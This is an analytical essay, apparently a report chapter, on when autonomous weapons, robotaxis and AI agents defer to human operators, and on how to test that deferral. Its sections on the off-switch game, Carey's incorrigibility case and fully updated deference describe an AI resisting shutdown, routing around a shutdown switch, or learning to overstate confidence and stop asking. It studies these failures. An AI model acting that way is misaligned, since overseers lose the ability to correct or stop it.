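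Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The army's own inquiry criticised that training for "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", and the army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the army had taught them.

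He criticized the designers for automating what they could and expecting operators to "take care of" the rest, with little attention to whether people could reasonably do that. A doubt protocol deliberately leaves operators the cases the system can't handle, so its designers have to show that an operator can decide them in the time available, which an army can't learn by testing only the software.

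The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. In an extract that Hawley quotes, it asked for exercises with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Both reports call for operators who can disagree with the machine. But the board also says that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A crew that questioned every symbol might have saved the two aircraft but let a missile through.

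Neither shootdown tested a doubt protocol. In both, the operators acted on a classification they believed was correct, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software warned them the classification was uncertain. A warning that the Tornado's track also fitted a descending aircraft might have made the operators who shot it down wait, but it might have made no difference, since the army had trained them to engage early.

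In a 2024 experiment on automation bias, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on how the classifier works could therefore make an operator trust it too much. But the participants were not soldiers and were not in danger, so we can't predict from this experiment how often a trained crew would make the same mistake.

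### When the machine is right to ask

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was loading students. The car had been uncertain and should have remained so. Waymo employs remote agents who answer questions from its cars but do not steer them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigators, describes the incident.

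A self-driving taxi in Texas was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. State law requires traffic to stay stopped in that situation. The taxi asked a remote agent in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

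The first stages of the doubt protocol worked here. The trigger fired, the taxi chose a safe holding action, and the message contained a specific question about the right object. But the human agent's answer led the taxi to abandon a correct stop and make an illegal manoeuvre. Four other drivers had passed the bus before the agent replied, which might have influenced the answer, but the investigators have not yet determined the cause.

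Waymo says that its cars can reject an agent's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it questioned gave similar assurances, and it cites the school bus case as a reason to doubt them. A system asks because it can't determine the answer itself, so it is also badly placed to recognise a wrong one. But it can treat the two answers differently. In the school bus case, "Yes" would have kept the taxi where it was, while "No" allowed it to pass children in the road, so the designers could require a second, separate confirmation before the car acts on a "No". A weapon could likewise accept one operator's refusal but require two approvals.

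An operator can be less accurate on the cases referred to him than he is on average. Suppose a drone sees 1,000 vehicles and refers the 100 it finds hardest. In tests on all 1,000, the operator is right about 900, or 90 per cent. But he may be right about 840 of the 900 easier vehicles and only 60 of the 100 hardest, which makes his accuracy on referred cases 60 per cent.

In the earlier example of 20 doubtful vehicles, the drone would then destroy about seven military vehicles and three civilian ones. An army that had tested its operators on an ordinary mix of vehicles would expect it to destroy 11 military vehicles and one civilian one.

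Cases that are hard for the machine may also be hard for people, depending on why the machine is uncertain. Dust that hides half a vehicle from the software hides it from the operator too. But a farmer may immediately recognise a bulldozer fitted with metal plates, even if the software was never trained on one. Operators should therefore help most when the software lacks relevant training, but the trigger for consulting them is worst at detecting this kind of uncertainty.

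Medicine provides some favourable evidence. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to use a diagnostic program's answer and when to use a clinician's, a form of learning to defer. In screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis, the combination was more accurate than the program or the clinicians alone. This supports the idea that people and software make different mistakes, and that a rule can exploit the difference.

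That result is retrospective. The researchers calculated it from stored cases with known outcomes, using opinions that clinicians had already given in their ordinary work. The clinicians might have looked more or less carefully if they had spent the day on only the scans that a computer could not classify confidently, or if they had known this about the scans. Measuring this effect takes a prospective trial, in which clinicians decide the deferred cases as they arrive. Even a successful trial would apply only partly to weapons, because a clinician can often order another test and doesn't face an adversary trying to mislead the scanner.

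### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Even a good operator can't help if there are too many requests to answer in time. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo describes how its cars responded in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they also sent what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" of requests. This created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

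The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's cars coped well early in the blackout. As the evening went on and they met more dark junctions, the requests began to overload the system. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over.

*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could have stopped several times, so this count doesn't establish that more than 1,500 cars stalled, as some reports say. The city's transport authority says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire (SFCTA, 2026). *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (KQED, 2026) reports that a dispatcher for the city's emergency line spent 53 minutes on hold with the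 company.

Stopping to ask was a cautious choice for one car at a dark traffic light, but hundreds of cars doing the same blocked the streets. Stanford CIS points out that some of the taxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software handles each car's question separately.

### Why the queue formed

Nobody outside the company knows how many questions the cars sent. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their vehicles request help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February, two months after the blackout. The Verge quotes the company as saying that exchanges with agents "typically last only seconds". The calculation below uses the 70 agents and 3,000 cars, but its other numbers are invented.

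Suppose an answer takes half a minute and a car normally drives for an hour between questions. The fleet then sends about 50 questions a minute. Each agent can answer two a minute, so about 25 of the 70 agents are busy on average. If the questions are independent, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of √25, or 5. Having all 70 busy would be nine standard deviations above the average, so in practice no car waits, and 70 agents might seem like too many.

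Now a power cut leaves 1,000 of the cars among dark traffic lights, where each drives for only four minutes between questions. With immediate answers, the fleet would send about 255 questions a minute, and the agents can answer 140. The queue grows, but not for ever, because a car that is waiting for one answer doesn't send another question. It settles when the questions arrive as fast as the agents can answer them. If w is the time in minutes from a question to its answer, that happens when

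1,000/(4 + w) + 2,000/(60 + w) = 140

The wait works out to a little over five minutes. Cars in the blackout spend more than half their time stopped at dark traffic lights, with about 560 stopped at any moment. If every city shares the same agents, a car hundreds of miles away with an ordinary question also waits five minutes.

Answering every car promptly would take nearly 130 agents, about five times the average need. The staff of 70 could handle any likely number of unrelated doubts, but the blackout caused the same doubt in 1,000 cars. Average demand is almost no help in estimating how many people such an event requires.

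Drone operators would have to handle such a surge before a deadline. On the farm road, the deadline came four minutes and 45 seconds after the first message. Suppose 30 drones over one district see plated bulldozers within the same minute, and four operators need two minutes for each question. They can answer eight questions in time, and the other 22 drones get no answer and follow their default. The operators could answer faster, but they would judge less well.

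Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". KQED reports that Waymo also improved staffing for major incidents, although the company gave the city no numbers. Telling every car about a power cut makes sense because it resolves the same doubt for all of them. An army could similarly have one operator identify the plated bulldozers, then tell every drone to leave them alone. It should be much more reluctant to tell every drone to attack, because if the operator were wrong, drones across the whole district would repeat the mistake.

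### How much does the operator contribute?

If an army says that a human decides every doubtful case, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) offers a way to calculate how much the human influences the outcome. This influence, called causal responsibility, is different from legal or moral blame.

Their measure uses entropy, written H, which expresses in bits how unpredictable something is. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. Let Y be the machine's classification and Z the final decision to attack or not. The human's share is

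responsibility = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is how unpredictable the operator's decision remains once the machine's classification is known. His share is therefore 0 if he always follows the machine and 1 if his decisions have no connection with its output.

Suppose the machine labels half the vehicles as targets, and the operator goes against it one time in ten, equally often for each label. H(Z) is 1 bit, and the remaining entropy is

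−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.47

so his share is 47 per cent. If he goes against it one time in a hundred, his share is 8 per cent, even though he approves or refuses every attack.

Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon with an operator who combines the machine's classification with information of his own. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, his share falls below 20 per cent. When it is more than three times as good, his share is close to zero. An operator who wants the best result should then rely on the machine almost completely. Demands to keep a human in the loop can therefore be "misleading and futile", in their words, because the army may hold someone accountable for outcomes that he hardly affects.

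The operator's share rises if he and the designers weigh mistakes differently. His share can reach 40 to 50 per cent when the machine is three times as good as he is and his threshold for attacking differs from the designers' by more than a factor of ten. An operator who is much more worried about killing civilians than the designers were has a good reason to disregard some of the machine's recommendations.

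These figures assume a rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and whose information is unrelated to the machine's. The Patriot crews did not know how often their software misclassified aircraft, and a drone operator who sees only the drone's own picture has little separate information. The calculation also leaves out time pressure, which is partly why it gives the same result whether the operator must approve an attack or can only veto it. That difference mattered a great deal once operators stopped answering in time.

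A more basic limitation is that the measure counts an operator's influence whether or not it is good. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent. The agent in Michigan had a large effect on what the taxi did. If a regulator required a minimum score, a company could meet it by hiring operators who disagree with the machine at random, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of how often the operator is right.

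The formula gives the operator in a doubt protocol a modest share of the decisions. Suppose a drone attacks 45 per cent of vehicles by itself, leaves 45 per cent alone and refers 10 per cent to an operator, who approves half of those attacks. Anyone who knows the drone's output can predict every decision except the referred ones, so the operator's share of all the decisions is 10 per cent. His share of the referred decisions is 100 per cent if the drone doesn't suggest an answer. If the drone labels the vehicle "armoured carrier" and the operator accepts its suggestion nine times in ten, his share of the referred decisions falls to about 47 per cent, and his share of all the decisions to about 5 per cent.

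## Will a system trained to pursue a goal still ask?

The drone on the farm road withholds its attack when a score crosses a threshold its designers set, so it doesn't choose whether to consult anyone. But an AI agent that plans its own steps towards a goal can ask a human or skip that step. Whether it asks depends partly on what its training rewarded.

### Fixed rules and learned habits

A *fixed rule*, such as KnowNo's conformal cut-off, operates outside the learned system and forces it to defer regardless of what it would otherwise do. A *learned disposition* to ask is a tendency produced by training rather than written explicitly in code.

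According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Anthropic's coding agent needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder, and it also asks for clarification "as needed". Users can switch on automatic approval, which lets it take many steps without permission. Whether it asks then depends mostly on its training.

Engineers can read a fixed rule and test it directly, and further training can't weaken it. But the rule covers only the cases engineers anticipated, and a system that plans may find a way around it. For example, an agent that needs permission to delete a file may overwrite the file with blanks instead. A learned disposition to ask can cover cases that nobody listed, such as an instruction with two reasonable meanings, but the next round of training may unintentionally weaken it.

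### How training can remove questions

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Suppose a system gets 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. Without help, it fails the task with probability e. If it asks, the human's answer is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

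If the grader catches every mistake, acting alone earns 1 − e on average and asking earns 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the agent does better by asking when e is above 0.15. This is the learning-to-defer rule in different notation. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies personal assistants whose stored memories an attacker may have altered, proves a version of this rule for a human who is equally likely to err in either direction.

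Real graders miss mistakes. If the grader catches only a share s of them and gives full reward for the rest, acting earns 1 − se and asking earns 1 − 0.05s − 0.1. The agent should then ask only when

e > 0.05 + 0.1/s

| Share of mistakes the grader catches | Asking pays when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 10% | never |

With the weakest grader, training favours an agent that never asks, even about tasks it nearly always gets wrong. This happens without any explicit reward for recklessness, because questions always lower the score and mistakes seldom do. An army would create the same incentive if it scored its drones on vehicles destroyed and rarely found out who was inside them.

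Removing the penalty for questions restores the incentive to ask, but the agent would then ask whenever its own error rate was above 5 per cent, even on trivial tasks. A fixed rule for when to ask avoids the problem only if the signal that triggers it is independent of the reward. If an agent must ask whenever its stated confidence is below 0.9, and each question lowers its score, training can teach it to state 0.95 even when it is less confident.

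### The off-switch game

A system might also have its own reason to ask, if its goal is to do what a human wants and it is unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot considering an action worth U to a human. U is positive if the action helps her and negative if it harms her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

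The robot has three options. It can act without giving her a chance to intervene, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, leaving her free to switch it off. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never worse than the alternatives:

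E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The human removes the harmful outcomes and keeps the good ones, so waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The drone's penalties from earlier can illustrate this. Relative to breaking off, destroying a real target is worth 20 and a wrongful strike is worth −1,000. The last column is for an operator who correctly identifies nine in ten real targets and nine in ten other vehicles.

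| Chance that the target is genuine | Best option without asking | Asking a perfect operator | Asking a fallible operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 (break off) | 16.0 | −5.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 (break off) | 18.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 (attack) | 19.8 | 16.8 |
| 0.999 | 19.0 (attack) | 20.0 | 17.9 |

With a perfect operator, the gain from asking falls from 18 to 10 to 1 as the drone's confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.999, and is zero when the drone is certain. With the fallible operator, asking is best only in the two middle rows. The arithmetic is the same as for thresholds set by designers, but here the system's own goal gives it a reason to leave the switch working.

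Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the incentive to wait, for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive = σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how much more likely she is to allow the action as U rises. The robot gains from waiting when it is unsure and she responds to U. It loses when it has a strong expectation and she overrules it for no good reason. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

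*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic. It extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't make a robot safe just by making it extremely unsure. In the original paper's calculations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A company selling such robots would face pressure to reduce their uncertainty.

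### A system that is wrong about its goal

The off-switch argument works only if the robot's uncertainty covers whatever its designers got wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen otherwise. (CIRL is a model in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what she values.)

A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it computes the risky action's value as either 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5 per cent of all cases the robot is faulty and the true value is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95 per cent can contribute at most 1.9, because no action is worth more than 2, so the average is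 negative whatever the human does.

An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects a value of at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. It is uncertain about the value of its action, as the theory requires, but every value it considers is positive.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the shutdown switch doesn't work, it takes that route and the average is negative again.

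Rewarding the robot for shutting down also fails, because robots that work properly shut down too and produce nothing. Another fix gives a robot that shuts down the reward it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly, for example because the robot can reuse the switch's parts.

Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified module working correctly, not on the designers specifying all of the robot's beliefs and values without error. This is the best argument for a fixed rule. The sign error is less contrived than it may seem. Software that gives a plated bulldozer a probability of 1 of being an "armoured carrier" is in the same position, because it calculates that an operator has nothing to add.

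### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game. The robot's only source of information about U is the human's decision about the switch. With other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also supported Carey's work, builds on this possibility in a broader objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an agent believes that people want either A or B, with equal probability, and scores 1 if the right one is achieved and 0 otherwise. If it guesses, it expects to score 0.5. If it lets people switch it off, and they have a 0.8 probability of achieving the right goal themselves, it expects 0.8. But if it avoids being switched off, studies people until it knows which goal is right,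 and then acts, it expects 1. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

If people want A or B, the result may be acceptable. The danger is that they want C, which the agent never considered. The agent then studies what people want and becomes confident in the wrong goal, because it treats their attempts to stop it only as evidence for choosing between A and B.

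Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied to this in an exchange with Yudkowsky published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, and that it might do harm if the agent is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the agent is sure that observing is harmless, the original argument applies and the agent should ask before continuing. He also objected that the agent becomes certain of a terrible goal only because somebody gave every better goal a probability of zero. If its beliefs exclude the exact truth but include a goal that differs by 0.1 per cent, people might still get 99.9 per cent of what they want.

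Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when it expects to find no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people can state today would settle on a goal far from human values. In his view, even a perfect rule would produce a system that never needs to be switched off, which is different from a system that would let people switch it off.

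The disagreement is about whether an agent can be wrong about its goal in a way that no evidence would correct. Russell is right that designers should not rule out the truth, but they may do so without knowing it. The drone's designers gave it no category for bulldozers, and it won't gain one by watching the road for longer. A description of human values is much more complex than a list of vehicle types, so designers seem at least as likely to leave something out of it.

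### What a system that asks can guarantee

Other research builds asking into the algorithm and calculates how much of it is necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The agent's score for each step is its chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and its overall score is the product of these chances. A system that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe, so a high average score per step isn't enough.

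*Regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole series of steps minus the agent's chance. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as the series gets longer.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. If all possible situations are divided into many narrow bands, and a coin toss determines the safe action in each, an answer about one band gives no information about the others. An agent that asks rarely has no answer for most bands, so it guesses and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long series of guesses a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would never have caused one.

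Two assumptions make the aim achievable. The first is that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn under standard definitions. The second, *local generalisation*, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

loss of safety from copying the action ≤ L × distance between the situations

L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. The agent asks the mentor at random intervals to learn the mentor's rule, and uses what it has learned to propose an action for each new situation. It then searches its records for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the new one, the agent asks the mentor. Unlike the "knows what it knows" learner, it may make mistakes, but they occur close to familiar cases, where local generalisation limits the harm.

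How often the agent asks depends on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Over T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), lowers the power to (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table applies both formulas to a million steps. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the need for help grows with n but doesn't predict how much help a real system would need.

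| Measurements per situation | Steps with a question, 2024 result | Steps with a question, 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but because a camera image contains thousands of measurements, a mentor might have to answer nearly every question for longer than any war lasts. The 2025 paper suggests starting the agent with existing examples, which would considerably reduce the number of questions.

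The successor's guarantees also cover reward as well as safety. An agent that always did nothing might avoid every catastrophe and be useless. Plaut and colleagues prove that their agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even when some mistakes are permanent and nobody can reset the agent. In their example of the difficulty, an agent without a mentor can only guess between two unmarked actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

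They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It relies on a perfect measure of the distance between situations, which they compare to having a perfect novelty detector. This is the main obstacle for the drone, because its software may treat the bulldozer as similar to the armoured carriers even though they call for opposite actions.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor wrongly approves strikes on bulldozers, an agent that makes the same mistake has no regret in the mathematical sense. The theorems also assume that the agent receives an answer before it acts, which jamming or a queue of questions would prevent.

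### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a list of possible models of the world, rather than measuring distances, and updates each model's probability as evidence arrives. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set level, β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models.

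Suppose the drone gives a probability of 0.90 to "armoured carrier", 0.06 to "family in a bulldozer" and 0.04 to "decoy". With β at 0.85, the drone considers only the first model and attacks. With β at 0.95, it must also consider the family, so it holds fire. If the family's probability were 0.03 and the decoy's 0.07, the drone would ignore the family even at 0.95, so pessimism protects people only if the agent assigns enough probability to their presence.

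An agent this cautious would seldom try anything new, so it needs a mentor to learn from. At each step it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its chance of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that designers can set β high enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes certain kinds of event unless the mentor has caused them first. The designers don't have to describe these events in advance, so the protection can cover ones they didn't foresee, such as an attack on a plated bulldozer. But once a mentor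 has mistakenly attacked one, the protection no longer applies to such attacks.

Plaut and his co-authors need a measure of similarity. Cohen and Hutter need the true model of the world to be on the agent's list, an assumption that Carey and Yudkowsky attack. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that making the list large enough to be safe also makes the calculations intractable.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a related idea. Its agent can't rule out that an event it has never seen will bring very large losses from then on, and it yields to a mentor when its expected value falls below a set level. The paper proves that the number of these safety deferrals stays constant however long the agent runs. The agent also hands control to the mentor to explore, on a number of steps that grows roughly as T^(2/3) log T. Over a million steps that is about 14 per cent, again ignoring constant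 factors. This growth doesn't depend on n, but the analysis still requires the agent's prior over possible worlds to include the real one.

### Do present systems ask?

Current AI models are neither rational players nor pessimistic agents, so whether they ask has to be measured. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no proper answer, for example because they lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise. A good model should decline to give a definite answer to these.

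Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at it, by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training had covered. The result is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, since training that rewards correct final answers gives no credit for "this can't be answered". But the experiment doesn't establish that cause, and its models date from 2025 or before. Declining to answer is also different from asking a question and using the reply.

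*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. A fixed rule that read this information directly could help, provided that later training didn't remove the information.

Evidence from actual work is more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers some 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex goals, users interrupted the agent in 7.1 per cent of turns, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4 per cent, more than twice as often as on the simplest goals. A system trained to pursue a goal can evidently still ask questions, at least when the developer also trains it to ask them.

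The reasons for stopping matter as much as the rate. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21 per cent, and to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent. Offering a choice is useful, but it doesn't prevent an accident when both designs are sound. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32 per cent of interruptions), some of which the agent might have asked for.

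These figures don't measure how often the agent should have asked and didn't. An agent that asks in 16.4 per cent of turns could be asking in every turn that needs a question or in hardly any of them. To count missed deferrals, someone would have to judge the turns in which the agent carried on without asking, and do so without knowing how those turns ended. Anthropic also studied its own product, with users who were present and could answer at once.

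Agents that learn from experience can also learn to stop asking. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) tests a language model that can consult other AI models and remembers how reliable they have been. In the harder of two settings, it consulted them on 85 per cent of questions when none of their information was misleading, and on 18 per cent when all of it was. Its accuracy fell only from 71.2 to 65.0 per cent, still above the 63.4 per cent it scored without advice. The accuracy of a version that had memory but did not consult selectively fell to 52.0 per cent.

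Consulting advisers less often is sensible when they are bad, and it matches the off-switch game's prediction about unreliable humans, but it would be dangerous in a weapon. An operator who refuses many strikes may look unreliable to software that has learned to expect armoured vehicles, especially if it gets no feedback on which refusals were right. The software would then consult him less in the cases where he disagrees with it most. An army could let the software use its memory of operators' reliability to choose between them, but a fixed rule should decide whether the drone asks anyone.

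Limiting an agent's questions creates a different problem, because it may use them up before it needs them. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave learning agents a fixed number of requests to an adviser and then changed their environment. The agents had used nearly all their requests by then and made only 1.0 to 1.6 on average after the change. The paper calls this a budget-limited pilot that can't properly compare the methods it set out to test, and proposes holding some requests in reserve. A drone with limited radio time would need a similar reserve, since questions about ordinary tanks in the first hour could leave it unable to ask about the bulldozer in the second.

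## What testing would show that deferral is reliable in novel conditions?

An army has to test a weapon on things it has never encountered to learn how often it will defer, because neither the weapon's rules nor its developers can supply that number. Published studies of novelty detection mostly count whether a detector flagged an input as novel, and the input is usually a photograph. A test of a doubt protocol has to follow each case from the sensor to the operator's answer and then to what the weapon does in response.

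### A claim that a test can refute

The claim that the drone asks when it is unsure cannot be shown to be false if the only measure of "unsure" is the score that makes the drone ask. A testable claim for the farm road might have three parts. First, when the drone encounters a civilian vehicle that its owner has armoured, over inhabited farmland in daylight, it withholds the attack and asks an operator at least 99 per cent of the time. Second, fewer than 1 per cent of these encounters end in an attack on the vehicle. Third, the drone asks about no more than 5 per cent of the enemy vehicles whose types were in its training data.

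The claim needs a separate limit on attacks because a drone can ask the operator, get the wrong answer and still kill the family. No finite number of trials can demonstrate a rate of zero, so testing cannot support an army's promise that no harm will ever follow. The claim also needs a limit on needless questions, because otherwise a drone that referred every vehicle to the operator would pass.

Testers should name the kind of novelty a test covers, so that an army can't test a system on oddly painted lorries and claim that the result applies to bulldozers. But if they announce that they will use armour-plated bulldozers, the developers can train the system on photographs of some, and the bulldozers will no longer be novel. The testers should therefore announce only the broad kind, such as civilian vehicles with home-made armour, and keep the actual vehicles secret.

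### Who decides which cases need a question

Someone has to label each test case before the drone is tested on it, so that missed deferrals can be counted. The developers shouldn't do this, because they know which cases are hard for their system and have a reason to choose labels that favor it. A panel that includes operators, a lawyer who advises on targeting, and someone who knows the local farm machinery could do it instead. They would see what the sensors record but not the software's scores, and mark each case "must ask" or "may decide". They could apply the legal standard of whether a reasonable person with the same information would still doubt that the vehicle is a military target.

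The panel should judge each decision by the evidence the drone had, not by what the target turned out to be. Suppose the testers put an army engineering vehicle on the road and nothing in the pictures distinguishes it from the villagers' bulldozer. If the drone attacks, scoring only the outcome would count the attack as a success because the vehicle is a lawful target. But the drone has missed a deferral, because it would have attacked the family on the same evidence.

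Experts will sometimes disagree about whether to ask a human. If two of five would ask and three would not, the cautious choice is to count the case as "must ask" when civilians may be inside, and to report such cases separately. Frequent disagreement would also be a sign that the army hasn't decided what it wants the drone to do.

### Building the surprises

Before the developers train the system, the army removes whole types of vehicle, such as bulldozers, from the training data and saves every picture of them for the test. The usual method of setting aside a random fifth of the pictures would put pictures of the same bulldozer, taken a second apart, in both the training and test sets. The army also holds back some sensor conditions, such as smoke or a scratched lens, and some settings, such as a particular valley or season. Testing each change alone shows which one causes the misses, and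 testing them together comes closer to wartime conditions.

Testing a system on types of vehicle that were left out of its training data is harder than it used to be, because developers often start from a network that another company trained on an enormous collection of pictures. That collection may include bulldozers, for example, even if the developer's own data doesn't. Without records of what it contains, testers can't tell whether a vehicle is new to the software.

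An independent team then builds the novel test cases. It should include people who think like villagers and people who think like the enemy, and it should have the budget to weld steel onto real tractors. The team searches for failures by altering a vehicle until the drone stops flagging it. This finds weaknesses quickly, but it can't show how common they are, because the team keeps only the cases in which the drone fails. To estimate a failure rate, the team has to draw vehicles at random from a larger stock that it prepared beforehand and hasn't tried on the drone.

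Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, warns that testers who find no negative evidence probably haven't looked hard enough. A perfect score may mean that the deferral trigger is excellent or that the surprises in the test were too easy.

Each novel case also needs a control. If the drone flags a plated bulldozer, the testers should put an ordinary armoured carrier in the same spot and light. If the drone flags the carrier too, it has reacted to something else in the scene, such as a hedge or haze, and might not flag the bulldozer elsewhere. Controls matter even more in simulation, because computer-made images can look unfamiliar to the software whatever they show, and the drone might flag every bulldozer for that reason alone.

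After the test, the developers should see the failures so they can improve the system. But those vehicles then become training material, so the next test needs new ones. Even a remark that the drone "had trouble with trailers" reveals something about the test. The old cases remain useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but success on them no longer shows how the drone handles unfamiliar vehicles.

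### Adding operators and breaking the radio

If half the vehicles in an exercise are strange, the operators will expect strange vehicles and look carefully. In service, perhaps one vehicle in a hundred would be strange, so a realistic trial with about 300 strange vehicles would need about 30,000 vehicles in total.

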